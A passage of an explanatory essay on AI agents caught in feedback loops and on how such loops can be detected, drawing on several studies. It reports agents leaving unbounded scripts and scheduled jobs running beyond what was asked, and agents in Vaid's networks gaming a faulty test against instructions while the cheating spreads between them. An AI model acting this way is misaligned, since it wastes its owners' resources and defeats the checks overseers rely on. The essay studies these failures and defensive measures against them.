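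The looping experiments involved two of the agents, Ash and Flux, both based on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A researcher who didn't own the agents gave the instructions, first asking Ash to look for recently changed files and keep checking until nothing had changed. Ash found one changed file, checked again at growing intervals for about three minutes, reported that the files were stable, and stopped.

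The next request was meant to make stopping harder. Ash had to write the time of its latest check into a file and keep checking whether that file was out of date, so every check would change the file. Ash handed the job to two background scripts, one to update the file and one to monitor it, and announced that the setup was complete. Neither had a stopping condition. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash listed the problems, including wasted resources and processes that would be hard to stop later. It then left the two scripts running and offered to build a bigger version.

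For the third attempt, the researcher asked Ash to compare notes with Flux on Discord. Flux received its own earlier messages and treated them as posts by a second copy of itself. It began publishing its source code to compare it with the supposed copy's. Ash correctly described the mistake but did nothing about it, and after about six minutes Flux sorted out the confusion and ended the conversation. A check that makes a bot ignore its own messages, like the one in discord.py's sample bot, would probably have prevented the episode.

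Finally, the researcher told both agents to act as relays. Whenever one posted a message, the other had to respond with its thoughts and a follow-up question. Each message therefore led to one reply, a gain of 1, and the instruction included no end point. The agents kept going for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. Without being asked, they also designed a protocol for coordinating with each other and turned it into a reusable set of instructions.

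Flux also created a scheduled job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash. A loop with a gain of 1 normally ends when a reply gets lost, but a job like this can find the last message and start the exchange again. Scheduled jobs often failed to run during the study, so it is unclear whether this one made any difference.

### What the relay cost

At an assumed price of $3 per million tokens, 60,000 tokens cost 18 cents. The true cost would be higher if that total covers only what the agents wrote, because a model generally has to process the earlier conversation again before each reply. If Ash and Flux exchanged 200 messages of 300 tokens each, the last reply would require processing 199 earlier messages, the one before it 198, and so on, for a total of about 6 million tokens, or $18. Twice as many messages would cost about four times as much. A loop that runs at a steady pace can therefore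 become more expensive every round, until the software begins to shorten the history, as OpenClaw does.

Even $18 is a small sum for nine days. The relay is weak evidence that agents start loops by themselves, because a person ordered it and gave no stopping point. In the first file check, the researcher's instructions did include one, and Ash used it. Shapira and colleagues also found that their agents rarely acted on their own initiative and tended to ask people for detailed instructions. They set out to show that certain failures were possible, and their study can't be used to estimate how often such failures occur.

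More worryingly, the person who ordered the relay wasn't paying for it. The owner stepped in only after more than a week. The background scripts in the second attempt probably cost even less, since they could run without calling the model, but they would have kept running after Ash finished its part of the conversation.

The experiments followed from a false alarm. Some of the agents had seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and shut one down. Shapira and colleagues later found that a user had been prompting the agents every few messages to write more. Without the user, the exchange would probably have died out, like the one between Xqbot and DarknessBot on Wikipedia.

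### Endings that get a reply

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an agent named Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Anthropic added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive and required Claudius to report to it in a chat channel for agents. Both used the same Claude model. Neither was instructed to keep a conversation going, but staff sometimes woke up to find that the two had chatted all night and drifted from business to "eternal transcendence".

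The duration of 12 hours and 47 minutes given in one message is a poor guide to the length of the conversation, because it comes from the agents' own list of claimed achievements, which also includes an "infinite pipeline" across four continents. The published messages are better evidence of how the exchange continued. Cash announced an "ultimate final achievement", and Claudius replied with an "ultimate final confirmation". Both messages read like endings, but each gave the other agent something new to answer.

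Ash had a similar problem during a dispute with one of the researchers in *Agents of Chaos*. It announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, then answered the next person who addressed it. Deciding to stop wasn't enough because it had no way to mute incoming messages.

The overnight chats resemble a pattern Anthropic had already described in conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) reports that more than 90% of those conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols with very few words. One proposed explanation is that each copy slightly amplifies the other's positive tone. If so, the loop resembles the price spiral on Amazon, though enthusiasm, unlike a price, presumably levels off.

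Ko and Geiping ran debates between pairs of models on 20 controversial topics. When two copies of the same model talked, the debates tended towards a style typical of that model, whatever the topic and even without assigned sides. When different models talked, some changed much more than others. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. A test of two identical agents may therefore reveal little about how they would behave with a different model. The researchers fixed the debates at 20 turns, so the results don't show whether the models would have stopped by themselves.

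The wording may eventually stop varying, too. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) reports that many conversations became repetitive when two models received only each other's output. But the experiment limited replies to 50 tokens, so models often had to continue a sentence the other had left unfinished. Agents with instructions and a job might behave differently. Anthropic got Cash to ramble less at night by giving it firmer instructions, which suggests the drift depends at least partly on the prompt.

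### Critics that never approve

Developers often create a loop on purpose by pairing an executor that does the work with a critic that judges it. According to tianpan.co, this can turn into livelock when a critic keeps returning a plan with notes and the planner keeps rewriting it. The result can be oscillation, escalation or mutual deferral.

In oscillation, the work returns to an earlier state. In *tides*, for example, a reviewer objects to a long function and then to the two short ones that replace it. The usual cause is two preferences that can't both be satisfied, so somebody has to choose between them. But a model can also oscillate without a critic. Ko and Geiping cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2025) in which a repeatedly paraphrased text ended up alternating between two states.

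In escalation, every revision is new, but the critic's standard keeps changing. *The Verifier Loop That Couldn't Converge* (tianpan.co, 2026) points out that the usual design assumes a critic always gives the same work the same verdict, which may not be true of a language model.

If the reviewer checks 20 points and wrongly objects to each with a probability of 5%, flawless code passes a review with a probability of only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. It needs 2.8 reviews on average, which wastes some time, but the loop ends.

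Now suppose the reviewer adds 20 more points every round, perhaps because its earlier comments give it more to look for. The chance that it approves flawless code falls to 13% in the second round, 5% in the third and under 2% in the fourth. The probability that it never approves is the product of the chances of rejection in each round:

0.64 × 0.87 × 0.95 × 0.98 × … ≈ 0.52.

So about half of flawless pull requests would stay in review forever. Most approvals would come in the first two rounds, and a developer who tried the reviewer on a few easy changes might see nothing wrong. Finalizing the list of points before the first review would remove the escalation, but the reviewer might then miss a fault introduced by a revision.

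In mutual deferral, the agents pass the decision back and forth while the work itself doesn't change. *The Closed-Loop Escalation Bug* (tianpan.co, 2026) compares this to two helpful colleagues who each insist that the other should take a job. Suppose Ana asks whether the table for her harbour should follow summer time. The helper passes her question to the fixer because the answer depends on the code, and the fixer passes it back because the answer depends on what users want. Both reasons are sensible, and each agent can report a successful handover every round, whereas nothing happened at all in the deadlock between the tests and the reviewer. The exchange continues until someone makes one of the agents responsible for the answer.

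### How often agents go in circles

Shapira and colleagues cite a failure taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues (2025), who found circular exchanges and spirals of wasted tokens across seven frameworks for building teams of agents. In that taxonomy, 15.7% of failures are "step repetition", in which an agent repeats earlier steps without progress, and another 12.4% come from agents that don't recognise when a task is complete.

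These percentages are shares of failures, so they don't show how often runs go in circles overall. An agent can also repeat a step without a second agent being involved. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the taxonomy to agents that carry out investigations and gives the same two percentages. Because the figures match exactly, they were probably carried over from the earlier work, so they don't count as independent confirmation.

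*Think Locally, Explain Globally* includes a separate, more informative comparison. With Gemini-3-Flash, step repetition appeared in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones. Some repetition may be part of exploring a problem, as when an agent rereads a file after changing it. Anyone who looks only at failed runs could easily mistake this repetition for the cause of the failure. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a newer taxonomy, but it covers only discussions that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't provide the same comparison.

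Searching the code avoids this problem, but it finds places where an agent could run indefinitely, whether or not one ever has. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, scanned 6,549 repositories and confirmed 68 loops without an effective limit, in 47 projects. Their search would miss a loop between two separately owned agents that meet only in a shared thread.

### Copying without a loop

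Contagion among language-model agents can look like a runaway loop because one agent's action leads many others to act similarly. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied agents that cheat on a task to pass an automated check.

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and gave them a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code failed. The instructions forbade the trick that would pass it. The agents worked for five rounds, and each could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. Vaid set up one agent in each network to cheat every round and another 64 to submit honest work. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The share of cheaters across the networks rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

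Copying can spread along a one-way path between agents, but a feedback loop can't continue without a return path. The planted agent would have cheated in every round even if no other agent had copied it, and a neighbour could learn to cheat from it without sending anything back.

Neighbours in the networks could see each other's code, so an agent that copied a cheat may have encouraged the agent it copied from to cheat again. This feedback could have contributed to the rise. But Vaid's smaller experiments show that agents copy cheats even without such feedback. In those experiments, agents read a record of work that teammates had already submitted. With GPT-4.1, a single cheat marked as accepted in that record raised the rate of cheating from 9% to 86%.

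The number of agents also limits contagion. In a network of 256, at most 256 can pick up the habit, however quickly it spreads. Only the capacity of the server or platform limits the three comment bots in *tides*.

Stopping the source is less effective against contagion than against a loop, because agents that have learned the trick can still use it. Rejecting the bad work doesn't always help either. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat. Warnings worked better. When the honest agents in the networks posted that the test was faulty, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% without the warnings.

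Not every model copies the cheating it sees. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, and it never cheated. The agents in the networks all used a different model, gpt-5.6-luna, and even they followed the rule when Vaid gave them a second problem.

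## Why an agent inside a loop often cannot see it

Agents can certainly notice trouble, as Claude Opus 5.5 did when it reported the faulty test in Vaid's experiments. But anyone who examines a faulty test can find the fault, whereas a loop may contain no faulty part. The argument that agents inside loops tend to miss them has five premises:

1. A loop is a property of a sequence of actions by several agents, while each agent judges one step at a time.
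2. Each step can be correct by the rules of the agent that takes it.
3. To recognise the loop, an agent needs a memory of earlier rounds, a way to recognise its own effects when they come back, and some knowledge of how the other agents react.
4. Deployed agents often lack at least one of these.
5. An agent that does recognise the loop can't end it without the means to stop and permission to use them.

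If all five are true, people can't rely on the agents in a loop to end it.

### A good reason for every step

A language-model agent often receives the whole thread before it replies, so it may be judging more than one step. If the helper and the triager in *tides* were language-model agents, each would receive a thread containing forty links to the manual. In other loops, the history is spread across several places. When Claude Code kept answering its own replies, they were split between two pull requests, and the fixer's loop runs through commits and test logs.

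Even a complete history in one place may not help. In *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues, 2026), models played a game of getting from one Wikipedia page to another by clicking links. Every prompt listed the pages visited so far, in order, and no other agent took part. Gemini 3 still revisited at least one page in 86% of the hard games.

In one game the target was Rojhuwas, a village in India. From step 8 until its thirty steps ran out, the model went back and forth between the pages for Rewari and Bawal, with a few detours. Its argument for each move is sensible when read alone. On the Rewari page it reasoned that Rojhuwas belonged to the Bawal subdistrict, so Bawal's page would probably list it. On the Bawal page it reasoned that Rewari was the district's main town and might have a list of villages.

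Whether a rule is right depends on what other agents and people do, and this can change long after the owner has finished testing. RussBot's rule, for example, worked until editors renamed the Nintendo category. The helper's rule can more fairly be called bad, because its owner should have foreseen that other bots write comments too.

### Remembering earlier rounds

Some agents start each round with no memory of the last one. The release job that made 119 version commits ran on a new machine each time. The repository recorded the earlier commits, but the job had no instruction to check them for a pattern.

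*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) found that giving an agent a transcript of what it has already tried can make it more likely to repeat itself. Gumaan showed six small language models a tool call that had just failed, along with the error message. When the models chose among four possible next actions, the probability of choosing the failed call rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after it.

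About 83% of the effect came from having the text of the call in the transcript, whatever result the transcript showed. An instruction not to repeat the call didn't help. Deleting the failed attempt made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because a model that always picks the most likely action does the same thing again when it receives the same text. Replacing the call with a short description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect.

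The largest of these models had 1.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and leading models are far bigger. The copying weakened with size, so it may matter little in leading models. But in *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, both models also kept repeating once repetition had started. An agent may therefore need a suitable summary of earlier rounds more than a full record.

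### Whose message is this?

Many loops start because an agent mistakes its own output for somebody else's. The first version of the helper did this, and so did Claude Code when using its user's account. Flux did it too, when it thought its own Discord messages came from a second Flux. In all three cases, the software around the agent delivered the agent's own message as incoming text.

Language models depend heavily on that software to distinguish their own messages from other people's, because it labels each message as the model's, the user's or the system's. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 25 openly available models the same text under each label and tested whether they could tell which messages were their own. Seven could, six processed messages with their own label differently but didn't recognise them when asked, and twelve did neither.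 Altering the internal values that carried the difference between labels eliminated recognition in all six models where this was tried.

Only the label differed in this test, and a shared environment often removes it. When the helper reads a thread on GitHub, its earlier comments may arrive as part of a user's message or as the output of a tool. They still carry an account name, but an agent that shares its account with a person has only the writing style to tell its own comments from that person's.

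Most models are poor at recognizing their own writing by its style. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which of the ten had written a text. They were right 10% to 11% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, and at most five of them ever named themselves as the author. When asked only whether they had written the text, they averaged 82% accuracy on short texts and 72% on longer ones, below the 90% they would have scored by always answering no.

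Other research is more encouraging. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which some models recognised their own text better than chance, and one in which extra training made models very good at it. Even a model with this skill would need other ways to recognise some of its effects, because a failed test has no writing style and the translator's French version of the helper's comment appears under the translator's name.

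Agents can also lose track of their role during a conversation. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) ran more than 2,500 conversations between agents and found that some agents abandoned their assigned role and began to mirror their partner. This happened up to 70% of the time, depending on the model and the subject, and 32.8% of the time even with advanced reasoning models. The problem appeared once conversations reached seven turns or more, so a short test could miss it. An agent that drifts from its role may also stop following instructions about when its job is finished. Making agents reply in a structured format at certain points reduced the rate to 9%.

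### What the halting problem rules out

An agent doesn't always need to know the other agents' rules to suspect a loop. Ash worked out from the messages alone what was confusing Flux. The helper could skip one reply, and if the thread went quiet, that would suggest its own replies were keeping the exchange going. But to be certain that a chain will never end by itself, an observer needs to know the rules of every agent in it, and even those aren't always enough.

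In 1936 Alan Turing proved, in effect, that no procedure can correctly predict, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Anyone who had such a procedure could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code, then runs forever if the prediction is that it will stop, and stops if the prediction is that it will run forever. Either way the prediction is wrong, so the procedure can't exist.

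The result applies to groups of agents too, because bots that pass messages and have unlimited storage can carry out any computation. But it rules out only a method that works in every case. Anyone who reads the simple code of the original helper and triager can prove that they will answer each other for as long as the platform accepts their comments. A checker can also return "don't know" or address an easier question. For example, Hou and colleagues looked for loops without an effective limit, which doesn't require predicting whether each one will ever run away.

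A system with fixed rules and a finite number of possible states is easier still, at least in principle. If it has N states and keeps running, it must return to an earlier one within N steps. Each state always leads to the same next state, so the system then repeats the same cycle forever. For example, if the file in *tides* and the next formatter to run are both the same as they were two commits ago, and nobody else edits the file, the two formatters will continue to loop.

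This proof requires an agent to see the complete state, and agents in a shared environment seldom can. The helper receives the thread but not the triager's memory, so two moments can look identical to the helper even though the triager is counting its replies and will stop at ten.

The complete state may also never repeat, since every new comment makes the thread longer. Ash's check wrote a new time into the file it was monitoring, and the release job wrote a new version number. People can see that these differences don't matter, but a program needs a rule about what to ignore. Waiting for an exact repeat can also take too long, because a memory of just 300 bits has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

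Language models vary their wording. *Agent MechSuits* (2026) uses an AI judge that counts repetition as a loop only if an agent produces nearly the same sentence at least three times, and its instructions exclude paraphrases. This suits its purpose of detecting models whose output has broken down, but it would miss a loop between two agents that keep rewording their replies. Many models also choose their words partly at random, so even an exact repeat shows only that the loop can continue, not that it must.

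A looser comparison would catch more loops. It could ignore times, version numbers and wording, and record only that a test failed, the fixer committed a repair and the tests ran again. But it would not distinguish a fixer working through twelve broken tests from one stuck on an expired password.

### Persistence or a loop?

Suppose the fixer has failed five times in a row. Whether it should give up depends partly on how common failures it can't repair are. Imagine 1,000 test failures in *tides*. The fixer can repair 980 of them, with a 40% chance of success at each attempt. The other 20 have causes outside the code, such as the expired password, so it can't repair them.

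| Failed repairs so far | Repairable failures left | Hopeless failures left | Chance that a failure is hopeless | Chance that the next repair works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 212 | 20 | 9% | 37% |
| 5 | 76 | 20 | 21% | 32% |
| 10 | 6 | 20 | 77% | 9% |
| 15 | 0.5 | 20 | 98% | 1% |

A rule that stops the fixer after five failures would be right 20 times and wrong 76 times. If an attempt costs $1 and a successful repair saves a volunteer $20 of work, a sixth attempt is worth about $6, so the fixer should continue. After fifteen failures, another attempt is worth less than 20 cents.

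If 200 of the 1,000 failures were hopeless, the chance that a failure is hopeless after five failed repairs would be 76% instead of 21%. The fixer's five attempts would look the same in either case, so it can't tell from its own thread when to stop. Real attempts also aren't independent. A fixer that has used up its five best ideas probably has less than a 40% chance with the sixth, so the true chances of success fall faster than those in the table.

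In the Wikipedia game, an agent that returns to an earlier page can still win. Gemini 3 did so in 13% of easy games and won 62% of those. On hard games it won only 10% of the time after a return, but these wins made up about nine of its 23 in 100 games. Stopping at the first repeated page would have saved many wasted steps on the hard games but lost more than a third of the wins.

*When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) points out that when an agent stops early, an unsupported interim result can also become the final answer. It warns that an agent's own claim to be done is weak evidence, and proposes that the agent submit evidence for stopping, which a separate program checks by fixed rules. People also stop agents too early, as the owner in *Agents of Chaos* did after a false alarm.

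### Would a stronger model notice?

The premise that deployed agents often lack something they need to notice a loop is the most likely to become outdated. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), a report on the model's tests, says that earlier models would acknowledge a mistaken pattern and then immediately repeat it. Experienced testers said this was the first model they had seen acknowledge such a pattern and then stop. Anthropic also tested whether models could distinguish real users' messages from imitations written by a model, and more capable models did better. An agent that can tell it is talking to another program has a reason to suspect a loop.

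Developers can also train models to judge better when to stop. *CaRT* (2025) trained models on pairs of nearly identical cases, where it was right to stop gathering information in only one of the two. This improved their decisions about when to stop, both in medical diagnosis and in mathematics.

Model size alone may not help an agent much in noticing a loop. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) found no significant correlation between a model's scale and its tendency to repeat itself on a test designed to provoke repetition. Reasoning models were more prone than others to repeating whole statements. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues judged that their agents, some of which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, could carry out tasks but couldn't reliably recognise when to hand over to their owner.

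One agent that notices a loop can sometimes end it. If a stronger model replaced the helper and stopped answering, the triager would have no replies to answer. But if there were three bots in the thread, the other two would continue. Most labellers and updaters also follow fixed rules, so new models would not improve them.

Nobody seems to have measured what share of deployed agents could recognise a loop. The known cases are a biased sample, because when an agent notices a loop in the second round and stops, there is nothing to report. Ash's first file check, which ended after three minutes, is on record only because researchers were trying to make Ash fail.

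### Noticing without stopping

Ziomek and colleagues read the reasoning behind 18 games played by Gemini 3 and 18 by Claude Opus 4.5. In nearly all the games with a loop, the model acknowledged that it had returned to an earlier page, but it often carried on looping. Noticing sometimes helped. In one game, Gemini 3 twice chose the link from the Parthenon to Athens for much the same reasons. On a later visit to the Parthenon page, it recognised the loop, chose Ephesus instead and won.

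*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap between judging and acting. The researchers gave seven agents questions to answer and a search tool that could silently fail and return irrelevant text. Each agent had eight actions. When the researchers asked about each result separately, the agents called the failing tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. But even after five such results in a row, five of the seven agents answered in at most 7% of cases. In the rest, they mostly kept searching until they ran out of actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered one of 284 questions at that point. When the researchers made it answer, it got 114 right.

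Giving the agents more information didn't close the gap:

- When the prompt stated the number of actions, the smaller models waited until the last one to answer. With twice as many actions, they made about twice as many searches and did no better.
- A running count of useless results didn't make the agents stop as the count rose.
- A written rule to answer after five useless results in a row had only a partial effect.

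The remedy that worked for every model was to have the surrounding software apply the five-result rule and then allow the agent only to answer. The threshold suited this test because any tool that recovered did so after at most three failures. If a tool took longer to recover, the rule could make the agent stop just before it did.

Without help, Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model whose decisions to stop partly followed the evidence. It still used all its actions on 45% of the questions where the enforced rule would have stopped it. None of these agents was communicating with another agent.

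Anthropic's system card describes 200 conversations between pairs of copies of Claude Mythos Preview, each lasting 30 turns and with no assigned task. In 55% of them, the copies ended up discussing why they couldn't finish, coherently but in circles. In one, a copy promised to let the next symbol be the last word. The other thanked it, and a turtle emoji followed. The set-up apparently gave neither copy a way to leave.

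Most agents have a way to end a run. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) surveyed how 17 agent frameworks (software kits for building agents) decide when a run is over. In several, the signal to stop comes from the model. OpenAI's kit, for example, ends the run when the model produces a final text of the right type and requests no more tools.

Ending a run doesn't end a loop if the software posts the agent's final text where it triggers another agent. To leave the loop, the agent has to finish without posting or stop new messages from reaching it. If nothing needs attention during one of OpenClaw's half-hourly checks, the agent can stay silent by giving a set reply, which the software discards. Ash didn't even have a mute function for Discord.

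An agent that notices a loop also needs permission to interrupt it. Ash diagnosed Flux's confusion correctly but did nothing about it. Nobody had asked it to intervene, and an agent that interrupts others whenever it suspects a loop could easily disrupt useful work. Companies have similar reasons to limit when an agent may end a conversation. Anthropic lets Claude end some chats, but only when the user asks or, as a last resort, when repeated attempts to redirect the conversation have failed and there is no hope of a productive exchange. A polite question from the triager about version numbers probably wouldn't meet either condition.

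## Detecting loops from outside

An agent in a loop may receive only part of the evidence, but whoever runs the shared environment can often assemble the rest. A maintainer of *tides* can list every installed bot, what starts it and what it writes, then use the list to look for possible loops before the bots run. GitHub also stores every comment, label and commit, so the maintainer can search those records for loops that have already begun.

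### Arrows between rules

Database researchers worked on this problem in the 1990s. Many databases can store rules that run automatically when the data change, and these rules can trigger each other. Lee and Ling (1999), in *Unrolling Cycle to Decide Trigger Termination*, give a payroll example. One rule raises an employee's salary whenever their allowance goes up. Another raises the allowance of anyone in the accounts department whenever their salary goes up. One pay rise for an accountant would start an endless series of increases.

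A trigger graph has a point for each rule and an arrow from rule A to rule B if A's action can trigger B. In *Behavior of Database Production Rules*, Aiken, Widom and Hellerstein (1992) used this kind of graph to test whether a set of rules must eventually stop. The rules must stop if the arrows form no cycle; otherwise, they may run forever.

Four of the bots in *tides* show how the test works.

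| Bot | Starts when | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| Updater | A library has a new version | A pull request with a commit |
| CI job | Someone commits | A test result |
| Fixer | A test fails | A commit |
| Labeller | Someone opens an issue or pull request | A label |

The updater's pull request can start both the CI job and the labeller, so the updater has an arrow to each. The CI job and the fixer have arrows to each other. None of the four bots responds to labels, so no arrow leaves the labeller. The only cycle is between the CI job and the fixer, so the maintainers need to examine only one of the six pairs of bots.

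Removing the fixer would break the cycle, so every chain would have to end. Without a cycle, a chain can pass through each bot only once, so three bots can't produce a chain of more than three runs. One run may start several chains, but their number would still be limited.

With the fixer in place, the graph shows only that a loop is possible, and this one ends as soon as the tests pass. Debray and Hickey point out in *Constraint-Based Termination Analysis for Cyclic Active Database Rules* that rules often repeat until the data meet some condition. A test that accepts only graphs without cycles will raise a false alarm for all such rules.

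### Fewer false alarms

Some false alarms come from drawing too many arrows. In *An Algebraic Approach to Rule Analysis in Expert Database Systems*, Baralis and Widom criticised the 1992 method for comparing rules too superficially. One of their example rules sets the interest rate to zero on accounts with a balance below 500. Another raises any rate between 1% and 2% to 2%. A rate of zero can't meet the second rule's condition, so no arrow is needed from the first rule to the second, but a crude comparison would draw one because both rules involve interest rates.

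The same reasoning works for bots. Suppose the fixer opens an issue when it gives up, and also starts whenever the labeller adds the tag "bug". This creates a new cycle only if the labeller tags the fixer's issue. If the labeller tags only issues written by people, the maintainers can delete the arrow from the fixer to the labeller.

Lee and Ling's basic method relies only on conditions that no rule can change, such as an issue's author. If the labeller instead skipped issues tagged "automated", the arrow would have to stay, because another bot could remove that tag.

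Lee and Ling also found a way to show that some genuine cycles always end. In one example, whenever a pair of numbers starting with 1 is stored, a rule stores a new pair containing the old pair's second number and a zero. The pair (1, 1) leads to (1, 0), which leads to (0, 0), and the rule stops because that pair doesn't start with 1. The rule can trigger itself, but it never runs more than twice for any starting pair.

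Such proofs depend on knowing the rules, and a language-model agent has few fixed ones. Its maintainers may know only what it has permission to write. If a language model replaced the labeller and had permission to commit code, the graph would need an arrow from the model to the CI job, even if the model never committed anything. Narrow permissions make the graph much more useful, because an agent that can write only labels can't start the CI job, whatever its model outputs.

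The graph also has to include every bot. *Cross-App Interference Threats in Smart Homes* (2018) deals with a similar problem in houses, where apps from different developers affect each other through the devices they control. For example, an app that turns on the television may unintentionally trigger another app's rule to open a window. It proposes checking each new app against those already in the home when somebody installs it.

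GitHub could do something similar, since it records which events each bot subscribes to and what the bot has permission to write. But the resulting graph would be crude, because any bot that listens for comments and can post them would get an arrow to itself, even if it ignores its own comments.

### Searching agents' code

A graph can also reveal loops inside a single project. Hou and colleagues built a tool called IAL-SCAN for their search of 6,549 repositories. IAL stands for "infinite agentic loop". The tool works in five steps:

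1. It reads a project's Python files and records the loops, model calls, tool calls, limits and exits. It also records data that grow each round, such as a conversation history.
2. It connects these in a graph. Developers often build agents with frameworks that choose and start the next step, so parts of a path may not appear as ordinary calls in the code. IAL-SCAN includes models of how eight frameworks do this.
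3. It finds cycles and keeps those that a running agent can reach and that repeat costly work or add to stored data. It discards common harmless cycles, such as code that reads a long list page by page.
4. It checks whether an effective bound covers each remaining cycle.
5. A language model, GPT-5.5, reviews the unclear cases. It can reject a suspected loop but can't add one.

An effective bound is a limit on turns, time or money that covers the whole repeated path and doesn't depend on an agent's judgement. Hou and colleagues found a loop without such a bound in a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA. If the model's reply is empty, the program adds the message "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and calls the model again. A usable reply ends the loop, but if the model keeps returning nothing, the program keeps calling it and sends a longer conversation each time.

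A limit in the wrong place can make a loop look safer than it is. Suppose the reviewer in *tides* keeps returning the fixer's work until the reviewer has no more objections, and each run of the fixer can make at most 20 model calls. The count resets whenever the reviewer returns the work. After 50 runs, the fixer could have made 1,000 calls without exceeding its limit. To cap the total, the maintainers also have to limit the number of runs. If they allow five, the fixer can make at most 100 calls.

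A limit on the outer process can miss an inner loop. According to *The cognitive companion* (2026), LangGraph, a framework for agent workflows, has a default limit of 25 steps. If a program keeps calling a model within one step, the step count doesn't rise, so the limit doesn't stop the loop.

### 68 loops without an effective bound

IAL-SCAN's code analysis found 340 suspected loops in 264 projects. GPT-5.5 narrowed these to 74, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects, by reading the code.

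| Pattern | Confirmed loops |
|---|---|
| Retries without a limit | 17 |
| Repeated tool calls without a limit | 16 |
| Chats between agents without a turn limit | 14 |
| Workflow cycles without an effective bound | 9 |
| Messages that start the agent again | 7 |
| Repeated runs, delegation or evaluation | 5 |

The 14 chats most closely resemble the relay between Ash and Flux. AutoGen, a framework for conversations between agents, lets developers cap the number of turns or end the chat when a certain closing message appears. A closing message does not effectively limit the chat if an agent has to decide to write it.

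In the six false alarms, a limit did cover the loop but was hard to find in the code. For example, one project relied on its framework's default of three rounds.

Hou and colleagues also tried two simpler methods on the 264 projects. The coding agent Codex found 50 of the 68 loops, and GPT-5.5 without the graph found 23. The comparison favored IAL-SCAN. Codex had three minutes per project and ran out of time or hit an error on 75 of them. GPT-5.5 received at most 80 files per project and 3,000 characters per file. The 68 loops were also the ones IAL-SCAN had found, so its score was bound to be perfect.

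The simpler methods were still useful as a check, because they led the researchers to seven real loops that IAL-SCAN had missed. IAL-SCAN had therefore found 68 of the 75 known loops, or 91%. Its true success rate is unknown because the researchers used the other methods only on projects where IAL-SCAN had already found something suspicious. Any loops it missed in the other 6,285 projects would have gone unnoticed.

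When the researchers repeated the whole process twice, IAL-SCAN reported 64 and then 60 of the 68 confirmed loops, because GPT-5.5 rejected different ones each time. Without GPT-5.5, the tool would have reported all 68, along with 272 false alarms.

IAL-SCAN covers only Python projects, and it can't recognise agents that make no progress unless the problem is visible in the code. It also examines one project at a time, so it would find no cycle in the helper's code or the triager's, because the return path is in the GitHub thread.

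### States that come back

When a graph contains a cycle that may not end, somebody can monitor that cycle while the agents run. For databases, *Compile-time and runtime analysis of active behaviors* (Baralis, Ceri and Paraboschi, 1998) proposed using the graph to identify the risky cycles and a monitor to check only those.

In the mid-1990s, commercial databases counted how many rules had triggered one another and stopped the chain at a set limit. Baralis, Ceri and Paraboschi (1995), in *Run-time detection of non-terminating active rule systems*, objected that a low limit would stop harmless chains and a high one would allow a lot of wasted work. They proposed checking whether a situation had occurred before, since fixed rules without outside input will then repeat the same cycle.

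A monitor can detect repeated states efficiently by storing a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the data, after every action. The two formatters in *tides* would produce the same hash every second commit. In the Gemini CLI loop, a hash of the issue's labels alone would have repeated every round, but a hash of the whole issue would never have repeated because each round added new messages.

Deciding what a monitor should ignore is harder in the case of the helper and the triager, because only their comments change. A monitor that ignored comments would find the same state after every reply, whether the two agents were stuck in a loop or two volunteers were having a conversation.

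People can also cause repeats, as when they kept renaming the article on relations between Japan and the United States. A monitor could reduce such false alarms by waiting for several repeats with no human edits between them. Anyone can compute the hashes for a public repository, but monitoring a private one requires permission to read whatever the agents change.

Some agent software checks the agent's own history for repetition. The detector in OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, checks for five patterns, including the same action with the same result at least four times and two actions that alternate for at least six cycles. The detector examines only events since the last user message. If the software delivered another bot's comments as user messages, each comment would restart the check, and a loop between the two bots could continue undetected.

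Even one agent's history may be incomplete. OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to language models, runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers. The developer's program never receives those calls, so it can't count them. OpenRouter offers a detector that can count them, but developers have to switch it on.

A reply in *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a forum thread about repeated tool calls and high bills, recommends stopping the run when a call recurs and nothing has changed. It warns against endlessly sending the model an error message about the duplicate, because that message can become part of the loop.

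These hashes would not match two paraphrases of the same reply. *The cognitive companion* proposes monitoring the model's internal values for signs that its reasoning is going in circles. This might catch loops even when the wording changes, but whoever runs the monitor needs access to those values, which users of commercial models seldom have.

### Following the cause

A trace records which action caused which. With a complete trace, a monitor can detect that a chain of actions has returned to the same agent, even if every message is different.

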